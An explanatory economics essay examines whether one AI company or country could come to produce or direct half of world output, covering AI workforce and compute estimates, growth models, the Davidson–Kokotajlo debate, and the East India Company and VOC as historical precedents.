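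AI can do only some of the tasks in most jobs. Suppose a lawyer spends 30% of the week reviewing contracts, which AI can do, and 70% in court and with clients, which it can't. Even if AI reviews every contract instantly, the lawyer can handle at most 43% more cases (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), however many digital workers the AI company can supply.

AI's capacity also differs from its use. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates that current AI can affect about 14% of the work Americans do and that people use it about 10% of the time when they could. Multiplying the two gives 1.4% of US work, which matches the 1.4% of world workers above only by coincidence.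 Fortune (2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, another Anthropic economist, saw no significant effect on the US labor market and that unemployment hadn't worsened for people in the jobs most exposed to AI compared with everyone else.

Price also affects the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. The customer keeps most of the difference.

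A headcount is a poor estimate of output share, but it can still show what an actor could do if it concentrated its AI on one goal. Leading AI companies had around 10,000 employees in total in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough count. If OpenAI had moved its 7 million digital workers to AI research, they would have outnumbered those employees 700 to one, at least on the tasks that AI could do. But they might not have made research anywhere near 700 times faster. Epoch AI argues in a more recent report that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results.

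### Who commands the rest of the chips?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The range depends mainly on how long new chips take to go into service. The table assumes a three-month delay, which gives a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows how many workers each company could run, at Epoch AI's conversion rate, if it stopped all research and training and used all its chips to run models.

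| User | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of world total | Possible AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74m | 11% | 25m |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58m | 10% | 23m |
| Anthropic | 1.19m | 7% | 17m |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00m | 6% | 15m |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62m | 4% | 9m |
| Everyone else | 9.9m | 62% | 144m |

"Everyone else" includes other parts of Google and Meta, which use AI chips to choose what people see on services such as Instagram. It also includes Google's cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and companies that run freely downloadable models or use AI for video and biology. Many of these chips could run digital workers, but no single actor directs them all.

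Ownership is more concentrated than use. The five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs's claim that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds is hard to reconcile with these figures, because Meta owned about 10%, leaving about 61% for the other four.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. A company can therefore gain or lose control of an AI workforce through a lease. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 4 million digital workers.

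Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could take over much of the remaining computing capacity. If they started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own every year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. This illustration assumes both companies can keep funding that growth, which OpenAI's recent flat revenue makes less certain.

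### How much of workers' income could go to the owners of AI?

Workers receive about half of world output. 80,000 Hours puts that half at roughly $50 trillion a year, though at today's output it would be $64 trillion. 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar share could go to AI labor once AI is better than humans at the vast majority of tasks, and that automating knowledge work alone might bring in tens of trillions of dollars.

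To see how much of this one company could earn, we can extend Amodei's revenue calculation to allow for competitors. If we hold world output fixed:

company's revenue as a share of world output = *L* × *f* × *p* × *m*

Here *L* is workers' share of world output, *f* is the fraction of their work that AI takes over (valued at human wages), *p* is the price of AI labor as a fraction of the human wage, and *m* is the company's share of AI sales. A monopolist that replaced every worker and charged the full human wage would take in 50% of world output. A company with 40% of AI sales, in a world where AI did 30% of human work at a tenth of the wage, would take in:

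0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.6%

That is roughly equal to Amazon's revenue share today. To earn tens of trillions from knowledge work, AI companies would have to charge close to human wages, which competition between them makes unlikely. They could also earn more if cheap AI labor made the whole economy much larger.

Korinek and colleagues model how AI could change the division of US income by 2030. In their model, the economy consists of tasks, and each task is done by labor or capital (which includes AI), whichever is cheaper. They vary how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The dollar figures below are in 2025 prices and use the GDP forecasts in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

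| US economy in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP | $33.5tn | $34.1tn | $36.3tn | $44.4tn |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Labor income | $20.1tn | $20.3tn | $20.4tn | $20.1tn |
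| Capital income | $13.4tn | $13.8tn | $15.9tn | $24.3tn |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, though knowledge workers earn much less and others earn more. Owners of capital receive an extra $10.9 trillion a year, equal to 8.5% of today's world output.

Only part of the $10.9 trillion would go to AI companies. The model has a single kind of capital, so it doesn't separate chips from factories or offices. About three-quarters of the rise in capital income comes from additional capital, and the rest from higher returns on capital. Pension funds and small investors could own much of the new capital. One AI company would need to capture about 12% of the $10.9 trillion for its profit to reach 1% of today's world output.

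The split of income between workers and owners also depends on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, labor's share falls only to 49% if capital is easy to add, because investors compete away the extra returns. If capital is hard to add, labor's share falls to 41% and the average wage is 9% lower than it would have been without AI. A lasting shortage of chips or electricity would therefore favor whoever already owned data centers.

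Korinek and colleagues also assume competitive markets, in which sellers charge no more than their costs. This rules out the case that matters most for concentration, in which a company with a lasting lead keeps its prices high.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, notes that the model behind the extreme scenario ignores the fall in spending that would follow if many people lost their jobs. She also reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within the next decade. Moll argues that such growth would require automation to spread faster than it ever has and people to keep buying more of whatever AI made cheap. However, at least two of the economists who reviewed the model for Anthropic thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also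 leaves out advances in robotics, which could automate physical work.

Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is, and the three differ little before 2028. Labor's share of US income would be one of the clearer signs of which scenario is happening. In the substantial scenario it falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as in the four decades after 1980. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share hit a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure uses a different measure from the model's 60%, and the share was falling long before AI could have affected it.

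## Could one country or company outproduce the rest of the world?

At today's growth rates, no country will come close to producing half of world output. The world economy is growing about 3.1% a year after inflation, while the US economy, the largest, is growing only about 2.1%, so its share of world output is shrinking. The idea that a country or company could outgrow the rest of the world depends on AI changing how economies grow.

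### Why growth might accelerate

A factory owner can reinvest profits in more machines but can't manufacture more workers, and machines add little without people to run them. If AI and robots could do the workers' jobs, the owner could use profits to buy more labor too, which would increase output and provide money for still more labor.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in 2025, give the simplest version:

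Y = AK + BL

Here Y is yearly output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. Suppose each machine produces enough to build 0.3 new machines a year and its owners reinvest all of it. A hundred machines become 130 after a year and 169 after two. The machines' output grows 30% a year even if nobody invents anything, while the workers' output stays the same and becomes a tiny part of the total. If better technology also keeps raising A, the growth rate keeps rising, which makes growth superexponential.

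A larger economy can also support more research. Doubling the number of machines and workers doubles output with existing techniques, and the extra researchers find new techniques, so output more than doubles. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that standard models with this property generally predict explosive growth once an economy can accumulate labor.

AI might speed up research before robots can do most physical work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research, but new ideas get harder to find. Growth explodes only if the two feedback loops together outweigh that difficulty. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields makes growth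 infinite within six years.

The software part of this loop depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AI that does its own research can keep speeding itself up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, but finds mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop. It also concludes that the productivity gains from automated research are still too small to start an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

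### Why it might not

The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else, like the court work that AI couldn't do for the lawyer.

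Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much weak links matter. If AI made some tasks infinitely productive and left the rest alone, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is those tasks' share of GDP, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* at 0.3 and assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would then raise output by only about 19% (they give 18%). The gain rises steeply with *σ*, reaching 50% at *σ* = 0.5 and more than 200% at *σ* = 0.75.

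Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, US growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. But this explosion requires machines to take over every task. Suppose that tasks making up 5% of the economy, such as running a kindergarten, always need people. Infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

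Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't accelerate until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation would arrive earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*.

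Other economists expect much less over the next decade. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points *a year*.

Natural resources could also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek don't expect them to stop it soon, since payments for them make up less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. But a fixed supply of land could keep growth from accelerating indefinitely. In their model, if land's share of income is 5%, a fully automated economy grows 20 times as fast as its technology improves, so if technology improved 1% a year, the economy would grow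 at a steady 20%.

Even very capable machines take time to spread. The economics blog ChatGDP assumes that the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully, with slow progress at the start and end, and then grow 18% a year. It contrasts this with a survey in which AI experts forecast only about 5% growth in 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly.

Explosive growth therefore seems to require AI and robots that can do nearly all physical work as well as office work. Faster research could bring such robots sooner, but it can't substitute for the work they would do.

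### How a larger economy could pull away

Faster growth doesn't change any country's share of world output if every country speeds up equally. The argument Davidson wrote for Forethought therefore also depends on the assumption that a larger economy grows at a faster *rate*.

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. Davidson's example makes it proportional to output. If the rate is *k* times output Y, the amount added each year is proportional to output squared:

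dY/dt = kY²

Dividing by Y² gives the change in 1/Y:

d(1/Y)/dt = −k

So 1/Y falls by *k* each year from its starting value:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(kY₀), when output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation has to fail before then. It still shows how a lead can grow, because an economy that starts larger has a larger Y₀ and would reach that time sooner.

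Suppose a leader has 60% of world output and everyone else, acting as one economy, has 40%. The leader initially grows 3% a year and the others 2%, so the leader's limit is 33 years away.

| Part of the leader's time to its limit | Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 3% | 60% |
| 50% | 17 | 120 | 60 | 6% | 67% |
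| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 30% | 86% |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 300% | 98% |

Most of the increase in the leader's share happens after growth has become explosive. If growth stopped accelerating at 6%, the share would have risen only from 60% to 67%.

The lead can also be measured in years. At 3% growth, an economy that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both economies follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but when output doubles every two years, that lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader would be 128 times as large. ChatGDP applies the same reasoning to poor countries. If they adopt AI ten years late, their average income ends up about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

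The argument fails if growth becomes fast but steady, as in the model with limited land. If two economies split output 60–40 and both grow 20% a year, the split stays the same. The argument also fails if permanent weak links slow both economies down again.

### Trade and the 50% line

Those calculations treat each economy as self-contained. When countries trade freely, they can buy each other's machines and use each other's inventions, so Davidson argues that growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc.

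Suppose AI reaches every country at once and the United States, with 25% of world output, tries to grow without trading with the others. The other countries can still trade with one another. If world output starts at 100, their output rises from 75 to 750 by the time they are 90% of the way to their limit, while US output rises from 25 to only 36. The US share of world output falls below 5%.

An economy with more than half of world output doesn't face this problem, because the rest of the world combined produces less. It can refuse to trade, or trade only on terms that preserve its lead. This is why Davidson sets the critical threshold at 50%.

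A leader that starts with a bare majority pulls ahead much later than one that starts with 60%, though. If the initial split is 51–49, the leader's share is only about 58% after 90% of the time to its limit has passed, and 84% after 99%. Davidson suggests that the United States and its allies could form a bloc with more than half of world output, but the shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, or 49% without Australia.

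To outproduce the rest of the world, a country would need more than half of world output. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Multiplying the United States' 25% share by eight would give more than 100%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of its output to everyone else's. That ratio is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11 of world output, or 73%. He gives the figure as "about 70%" in his summary.

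The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is weak because Britain's rise took 400 years and began more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Britain also started from a very small share of world output and never came near half.

Davidson's argument requires less than an eightfold rise. The United States would produce half of world output if its output tripled relative to everyone else's, and China would need about a fivefold rise. At purchasing power parity, the United States would need an almost sixfold rise. If US growth were 0.7 percentage points higher than the rest of the world's, tripling would take about 157 years. If the United States grew 10% a year and everyone else 3%, it would take about 17 years.

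Even if weak links limit growth as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, one country could still outproduce the rest of the world. If the United States automated 95% of its economy and kept the whole 3.6-fold gain to itself, it would have about 55% of world output. But growth would then slow, so it couldn't use its majority to leave everyone else behind.

### Could the leader do without everyone else?

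The models treat output as a single good, but an economy needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes them all. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate much of what ASML knows before it could build more of these machines.

Davidson accepts that withdrawing from world trade would be expensive but thinks a leader might still do it. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with 60% of world output would still have 60%. If its economy then doubled every year, it would regain its earlier output in under two years. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get a trade deal that protected its lead.

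This assumes that the leader and the other countries lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third of its previous level and the others' to a half, a 60–40 split would become 50–50. Countries that make something the leader can't replace therefore have more bargaining power than their output shares suggest.

### Could others copy the leader?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new techniques, whereas others can copy them. Partly for this reason, China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model using training techniques that American companies had developed. Just seeing OpenAI's published results for its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build.

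Copying would be hard to stop because American companies would profit from selling their technology abroad. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by helping a German manufacturer build robots in its existing factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for the contract, the Germans might keep most of the gains.

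A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many such sales, which would make its own country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort and would conflict with American values. Such an effort might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. Diffusion is the part of the argument Davidson is least certain about.

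Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied that even a small country with a lead of months might outgrow the rest of the world. If AI made the leader's research and industry move 100 times faster, a six-month lead would be like 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to work out how the leader's products were made, and by then the products would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would do the secret work instead of people.

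Kokotajlo gave Israel as an example, assuming nobody attacked or blockaded it. He conceded that if Israel had only 5% of the world's computing power, the United States would probably catch up quickly.

Davidson had assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. After Kokotajlo explained that he was imagining a leader far ahead of everyone else, Davidson agreed that reverse engineering might be too slow. But he expected progress in AI software to level off eventually. Others would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if building the new factories took years.

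They mainly disagreed about how fast the physical economy could grow during the lead. A country with 1% of world output would have to grow 99-fold relative to everyone else to reach half. That is 6.6 doublings, or one every four weeks for six months. Kokotajlo thinks something like this is possible, perhaps with microscopic machines designed by AI, but he puts the odds of such rapid progress below 50%. A short lead in software wouldn't be enough unless physical production also grew extraordinarily fast.

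### Could the lead last?

Outgrowing the rest of the world might set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson doubts that this fear would stop everyone. Some people would take the risk, as people who join coups do, and AI might help members of a bloc make promises they couldn't break. Davidson puts more weight on two other replies. The members might share an ideology, such as democracy, that gives them no reason to split again, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply assumes that the government can control its richest companies, which could be hard if one of them had most of the AI.

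Even a very large lead could eventually shrink. Once the leader had discovered most useful technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. Davidson thinks a country could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on the planet combined.

Suppose the leader has 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's energy. Its share stays the same, but the others can no longer catch up just by copying its technology. Space would increase the leader's share only if arriving first let it take more than 90%, and Davidson doesn't know whether it would. Either way, a country would probably need a large lead before space could make that lead permanent.

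### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Its AI workforce would then do nearly all of the world's cognitive work. But to produce more than everyone else, the company would also need factories, robots and power plants.

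The rest of the world's $400 trillion of productive capital is far too much for one company to buy. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital, more than four times what Amazon planned to invest in 2026, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If that capital can build copies of itself and doubles every month, it grows to:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The table shows what happens at slower rates, if the rest of the world doesn't grow at all.

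| Capital doubles every | Company's capital after 9 months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Month | $512tn | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23tn | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8tn | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8tn | 4.3 years |
| Year | $1.7tn | 8.6 years |

Davidson expected capital to double about once a year when AI could first do all human work. At that rate, the company's capital would fall short of the world's by a factor of more than 200. The target has also risen. Davidson assumed world capital was four times a world output of $100 trillion. Output is now $128 trillion, so the same ratio gives $512 trillion, which nine monthly doublings would only just match.

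Davidson later revised the argument to start the nine months after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, because a rival that catches up before then still doesn't have equally good AI. By that point the company would have much more capable AI and more experience experimenting with robots, so monthly doubling seemed more plausible. In a reply to a reader, he suggested a likelier version might involve a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital that doubles monthly at first. Six such doublings would produce only $16 trillion, so the doubling time would have to keep getting much shorter. He said he would still bet against the company.

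A company could keep its technology from spreading more easily than a country could, because a single management decides what to sell. But it would need help from other companies such as ASML, which could demand a large part of the profits, or wait six months and work with a rival. The company would also have to hold off its own government, which would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

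Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how AI companies could gain a larger share of world output without explosive growth. Governments give the companies special legal treatment to help them compete with other countries, and the companies use that advantage to buy up industries such as energy and logistics. Carvalho calls this an "AI black hole" and presents it as an unlikely worst case. World output might shrink as AI replaced people, which would raise the companies' share if their own output did not fall. But buying half the world's capital would take far more money than any company has now.

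### Could one organization direct half the world's production?

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the regulars like, and a shipping agent knows which trucks will be half empty tomorrow. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, and it can be out of date by the time it reaches the planner.

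In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI eases both parts of this problem. Sales records, sensors and transcripts can capture knowledge that used to stay in people's heads, and AI can process far more of it than any manager could.

In their model, a company chooses between owning all its sites centrally and letting local managers own them. A café manager who owns the café has more reason to learn what the neighborhood likes. Headquarters, on the other hand, can coordinate the sites, but only as many as it can keep track of. Central ownership is certain to produce more value if:

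λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the sites. N is the number of sites, K is the number headquarters can handle, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 sites and α is 0.2. Then λ has to be above 6 if headquarters can handle 20 sites, but only above 1.2 if AI lets it handle all 100.

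Some companies centralized decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when its stores should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite in 1987, and staff at headquarters decided what each store would stock. But these chains run many similar stores, and Walmart produces at most 0.2% of world output. Producing half of world output would mean producing at least 250 times as much as Walmart, across hospitals, mines, farms and thousands of other kinds of work.

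Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several reasons for leaving some decisions to local people or AI systems. AI can do badly in rare situations with little data, and laws may require a human doctor or pilot to take responsibility. Distance also causes delays. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, so a company couldn't run factories on Mars minute by minute from Earth. Still, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves.

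A company wouldn't have to plan everything centrally to outgrow the world. It could own thousands of businesses that set their own prices and trade with one another, while headquarters decided only where profits went and which technology outsiders could buy. That would avoid much of Hayek's problem, but each business would then have a reason to sell technology that headquarters wanted to keep secret. Human managers might sell it anyway, but AI managers that reliably followed headquarters' rules would make it much easier to combine local decisions with central control.

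## What did the chartered trading companies control, and how did they come to govern?

The English East India Company and the Dutch East India Company (the VOC, from its Dutch initials) were chartered companies, private firms to which a state had given a trade monopoly and some of its own powers. Each began to rule foreign populations when its trade was worth roughly 0.1% of world output or less, and neither ever controlled close to half of world output.

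Elizabeth I chartered the English company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a fifteen-year monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Anyone else who traded there could lose their ship and cargo. The Dutch parliament created the VOC in 1602 by merging six rival firms. Its charter let it build forts, appoint governors, keep an army and make treaties anywhere between South Africa and Japan, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Dutch East India Company (VOC)*. Charles II gave the English company similar rights of war and treaty after 1660.

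### What they controlled

De Vries (2010), in *The limits of globalization in the early modern world*, calculates that all of Asia sent Europe only about 50,000 tons of goods a year in the late 1700s, which would fit on one large modern container ship. American sugar shipped to Europe weighed four times as much. But tea and silk were worth far more per ton than sugar, so value is a better measure of the trade's importance than weight. Bowen (2008), in *Re-imagining, reconstructing, and re-estimating British trade with Asia*, uses customs data to tabulate the East Indies' share of British trade, counting everywhere beyond the Cape of Good Hope, including China, as the East Indies.

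*The world's first stock exchange* (Petram, 2011) gives the Dutch company's capital and share prices. *VOC*, a blog series by Eltaher, puts Dutch output in the early 1600s at 300–400 million guilders a year.

| Date | What the company had | Set against |
|---|---|---|
| 1602 | VOC: capital of 6.4m guilders | About 2% of a year's Dutch output |
| 1637 | VOC: market value of about 19m guilders | 5–6% of a year's Dutch output |
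| 1752–54 | English company: most of Britain's legal trade with the East Indies | 13% of British imports, 8% of exports |
| 1757 | English company: 3,100 troops at Plassey | About 50,000 on the other side |
| 1765 | English company: the right to tax 20–30m people | About three times the population of Great Britain |
| 1784–86 | English company: a large part of Britain's trade with the East Indies | 22% of British imports, 13% of exports |
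| Early 1800s | English company: up to about 260,000 soldiers | At times twice the British Army |
| 1858 | English company: 1.94m km² of territory | Eight times the area of today's UK, or 1.3% of the world's land |

### Did the East India Company carry half of world trade?

The publisher's description of Farrington (2002), a British Library book, attributes half of the world's trade to the Company. AM Digital, which publishes the Company's archives online, gives the share as nearly half, but its *Selection Criteria* for the same archive says "over a quarter". Neither the publisher's description nor AM Digital's higher figure comes with a source.

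The economist Richard Baldwin, in The Wire's *Who was most dominant in world trade*, estimates that the whole of Britain had 48% of world trade in 1808, when war had cut off much of Europe's trade, and 20% by 1840. In 1804–06, the East Indies accounted for 14.4% of British imports and 6.5% of exports. If the Company had carried all of that, its share of world trade would have been somewhere between these two figures:

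48% × 6.5% ≈ 3%

48% × 14.4% ≈ 7%

The East India Company didn't handle all British trade with India. According to figures for 1790 from David Scott, one of its directors, the Company accounted for only a quarter of British exports to India by value. The rest belonged to ships' officers trading on their own account, or to British merchants who used foreign ships to get around the monopoly. Bowen treats these figures with caution because Scott wanted to open the trade to competitors.

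The calculation also leaves out the Company's trade between Asian ports, but that trade would have had to be many times larger than its trade with Britain to bring the total near half.

The claim may come from confusing different shares of trade. ProMarket, an economics publication, gives the English share of *Asian* trade as a quarter in 1650 and a third in 1780. Or someone may have attributed Britain's share of world trade, which was briefly close to half, to the Company.

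### Was the VOC worth trillions of dollars?

Visual Capitalist's *Visualizing the most valuable companies of all time* values the VOC at $7.9 trillion during the Dutch tulip bubble of 1637, and credits the figure to Alex Planes of the investment site The Motley Fool. World History Encyclopedia's *Dutch East India Company* repeats the figure, and a 2025 version on Voronoi raises it to $10.2 trillion. All three start from a market value of 78 million guilders.

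Petram's share prices imply a much lower value. Investors had put in 6.43 million guilders, and in October 1637 the shares traded at 297% of face value, so the company was worth about 19 million guilders. (This is slightly high, because it uses the Amsterdam price, and shares in the company's smaller branches were cheaper.) For the company to be worth 78 million, its shares would have had to trade above 1,200% of face value. According to Hart Amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market*, they sold for five times face value at the end of the century, which gives 32 million.

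The conversion into dollars is a far bigger mistake, because it values each guilder at about $100,000. Petram's conversion, based on what a guilder could buy, values one at about €16 and the whole company at about €300 million.

Purchasing power understates how important a firm was in a much poorer world, so Eltaher compares the VOC with world output and gets $1–1.5 trillion in today's terms. That method is better, but Eltaher still uses the figure of 78 million guilders and assumes that the Dutch produced 4–5% of world output. The Dutch were fewer than 2 million of the world's roughly 550 million people, so their output per person would have had to be more than ten times the world average. If it was three times the average, their share was about 1%, and the VOC's 19 million guilders would equal 0.05–0.06% of a year's world output. The same fraction of world output today is about $70 billion,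 less than a twentieth of Anthropic's market value.

### Why traders wanted taxes

Trade with Asia became less profitable. De Vries shows that in the 1640s the VOC sold goods in Europe for about four times what it had paid for them in Asia, but by the 1750s for only 2.2 times as much. The companies had to compete with each other and with Asian merchants. Someone who held VOC shares from 1602 to 1648 earned 27% a year, but later buyers would generally have done as well with government bonds.

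A company could escape this squeeze by ruling the places its goods came from. By the 1650s the VOC controlled the islands that grew cloves, nutmeg and mace, where it limited production and dictated the price. It also destroyed clove trees on islands it didn't control. In the 1720s it moved most of its coffee buying from Mocha, in Yemen, to Java, where it could set the growers' price. But it couldn't dictate what European customers paid. Cheap Caribbean coffee kept pushing the price down, and by the 1770s Asia supplied less than a tenth of Europe's coffee.

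Companies that governed territory could also tax it. Taxes made up less than 10% of the Dutch East India Company's (VOC's) revenue in Asia in the 1600s, but their share rose from 28% to 44% during the 1760s. De Vries thinks the VOC's territories nevertheless always cost more to defend and run than they brought in. The VOC went bankrupt in the 1790s, and the Dutch state took over its possessions.

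### How the English company took Bengal

The English company began with trading posts and fortified many of them. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes an agent named Day, whose job was to find a site near India's weaving towns where ships could anchor and the Company could build a fort. The site became Madras. In 1686 the Company went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost.

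By 1757 the Mughal Empire had broken up into provinces whose governors were independent in practice. Bengal was one of the richest. At Plassey, on 23 June, Robert Clive led 3,100 East India Company troops, about two-thirds of them Indian, against the army of Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah. Several of the nawab's commanders had secretly agreed to change sides, and so had Jagat Seth, Bengal's most powerful banker. The Company lost 27 men. It then made one of the defecting commanders, Mir Jafar, the new nawab.

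In 1764 the Company defeated an alliance that included the Mughal emperor. The next year the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighboring provinces. The Company could now buy Indian cloth with Indian taxes and ship it to London. De Vries reports that it had no need to send silver to Asia from 1760 to 1784. Bowen describes the new system as a way of transferring tribute through trade.

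At first the Company collected Bengal's taxes while the nawab remained responsible for governing. When the rains failed in 1769, the Company and the nawab didn't trust each other and handled the resulting famine badly. By one estimate, 10 million people died. The Company took over Bengal's government in 1772.

Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. ProMarket writes that by 1800 the Company ruled one-fifth of the world with an army larger than England's. The comparison of armies is plausible, but one-fifth is too high. The Company held less than a fifth of the world's land, and all of India had only about a fifth of the world's people, many of whom the Company did not yet rule.

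### How Parliament took control back

The Company claimed that Bengal's taxes belonged to it alone, not to the Crown. This provoked Parliament into a series of fights over where the Company's authority came from, according to The World's *Company and state part I* (2022). The Company was also short of money. Its shares had reached £284 by 1769 and then lost more than half their value, and in 1772 it had to ask the government for a loan.

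| Year | What the law did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Limited dividends, and set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta | Trade, taxes and army |
| 1784 | Gave a government Board of Control authority over political and military policy | Trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The monopoly of trade with China |
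| 1833 | Ended the China monopoly and the Company's trading | The administration of India, on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred its territory and army to the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 | Almost nothing, until it dissolved in 1874 |

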